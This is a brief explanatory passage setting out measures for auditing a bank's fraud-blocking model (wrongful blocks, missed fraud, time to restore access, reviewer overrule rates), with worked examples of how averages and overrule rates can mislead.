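| Wrongful blocks | Honest payments in a random sample of blocks, by size and customer group | Successful appeals leave out everyone who gave up |
| Missed fraud | Fraud among passed payments, by the month of payment | Recent months look good because reports are still arriving |
| Time to restore access | Time from the block until the customer can pay again | An average of closed cases leaves out people still waiting |
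| Reviewers overruling the model | Share of recommendations changed, counted separately for blocks and releases | A low rate can mean a good model or careless reviewers |

If a bank unfreezes 90 accounts after two days and leaves another 10 frozen for two months, the average freeze among its closed cases is still two days. The bank should also report how many customers have been waiting for more than a week.

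Interpreting the rate at which reviewers overrule the model requires an independent measure of the model's mistakes, from planted cases or a random sample. If 30 of every 100 blocks that a model recommends are wrong and reviewers overrule only 2 of the 100, they approve at least 28 wrongful blocks.
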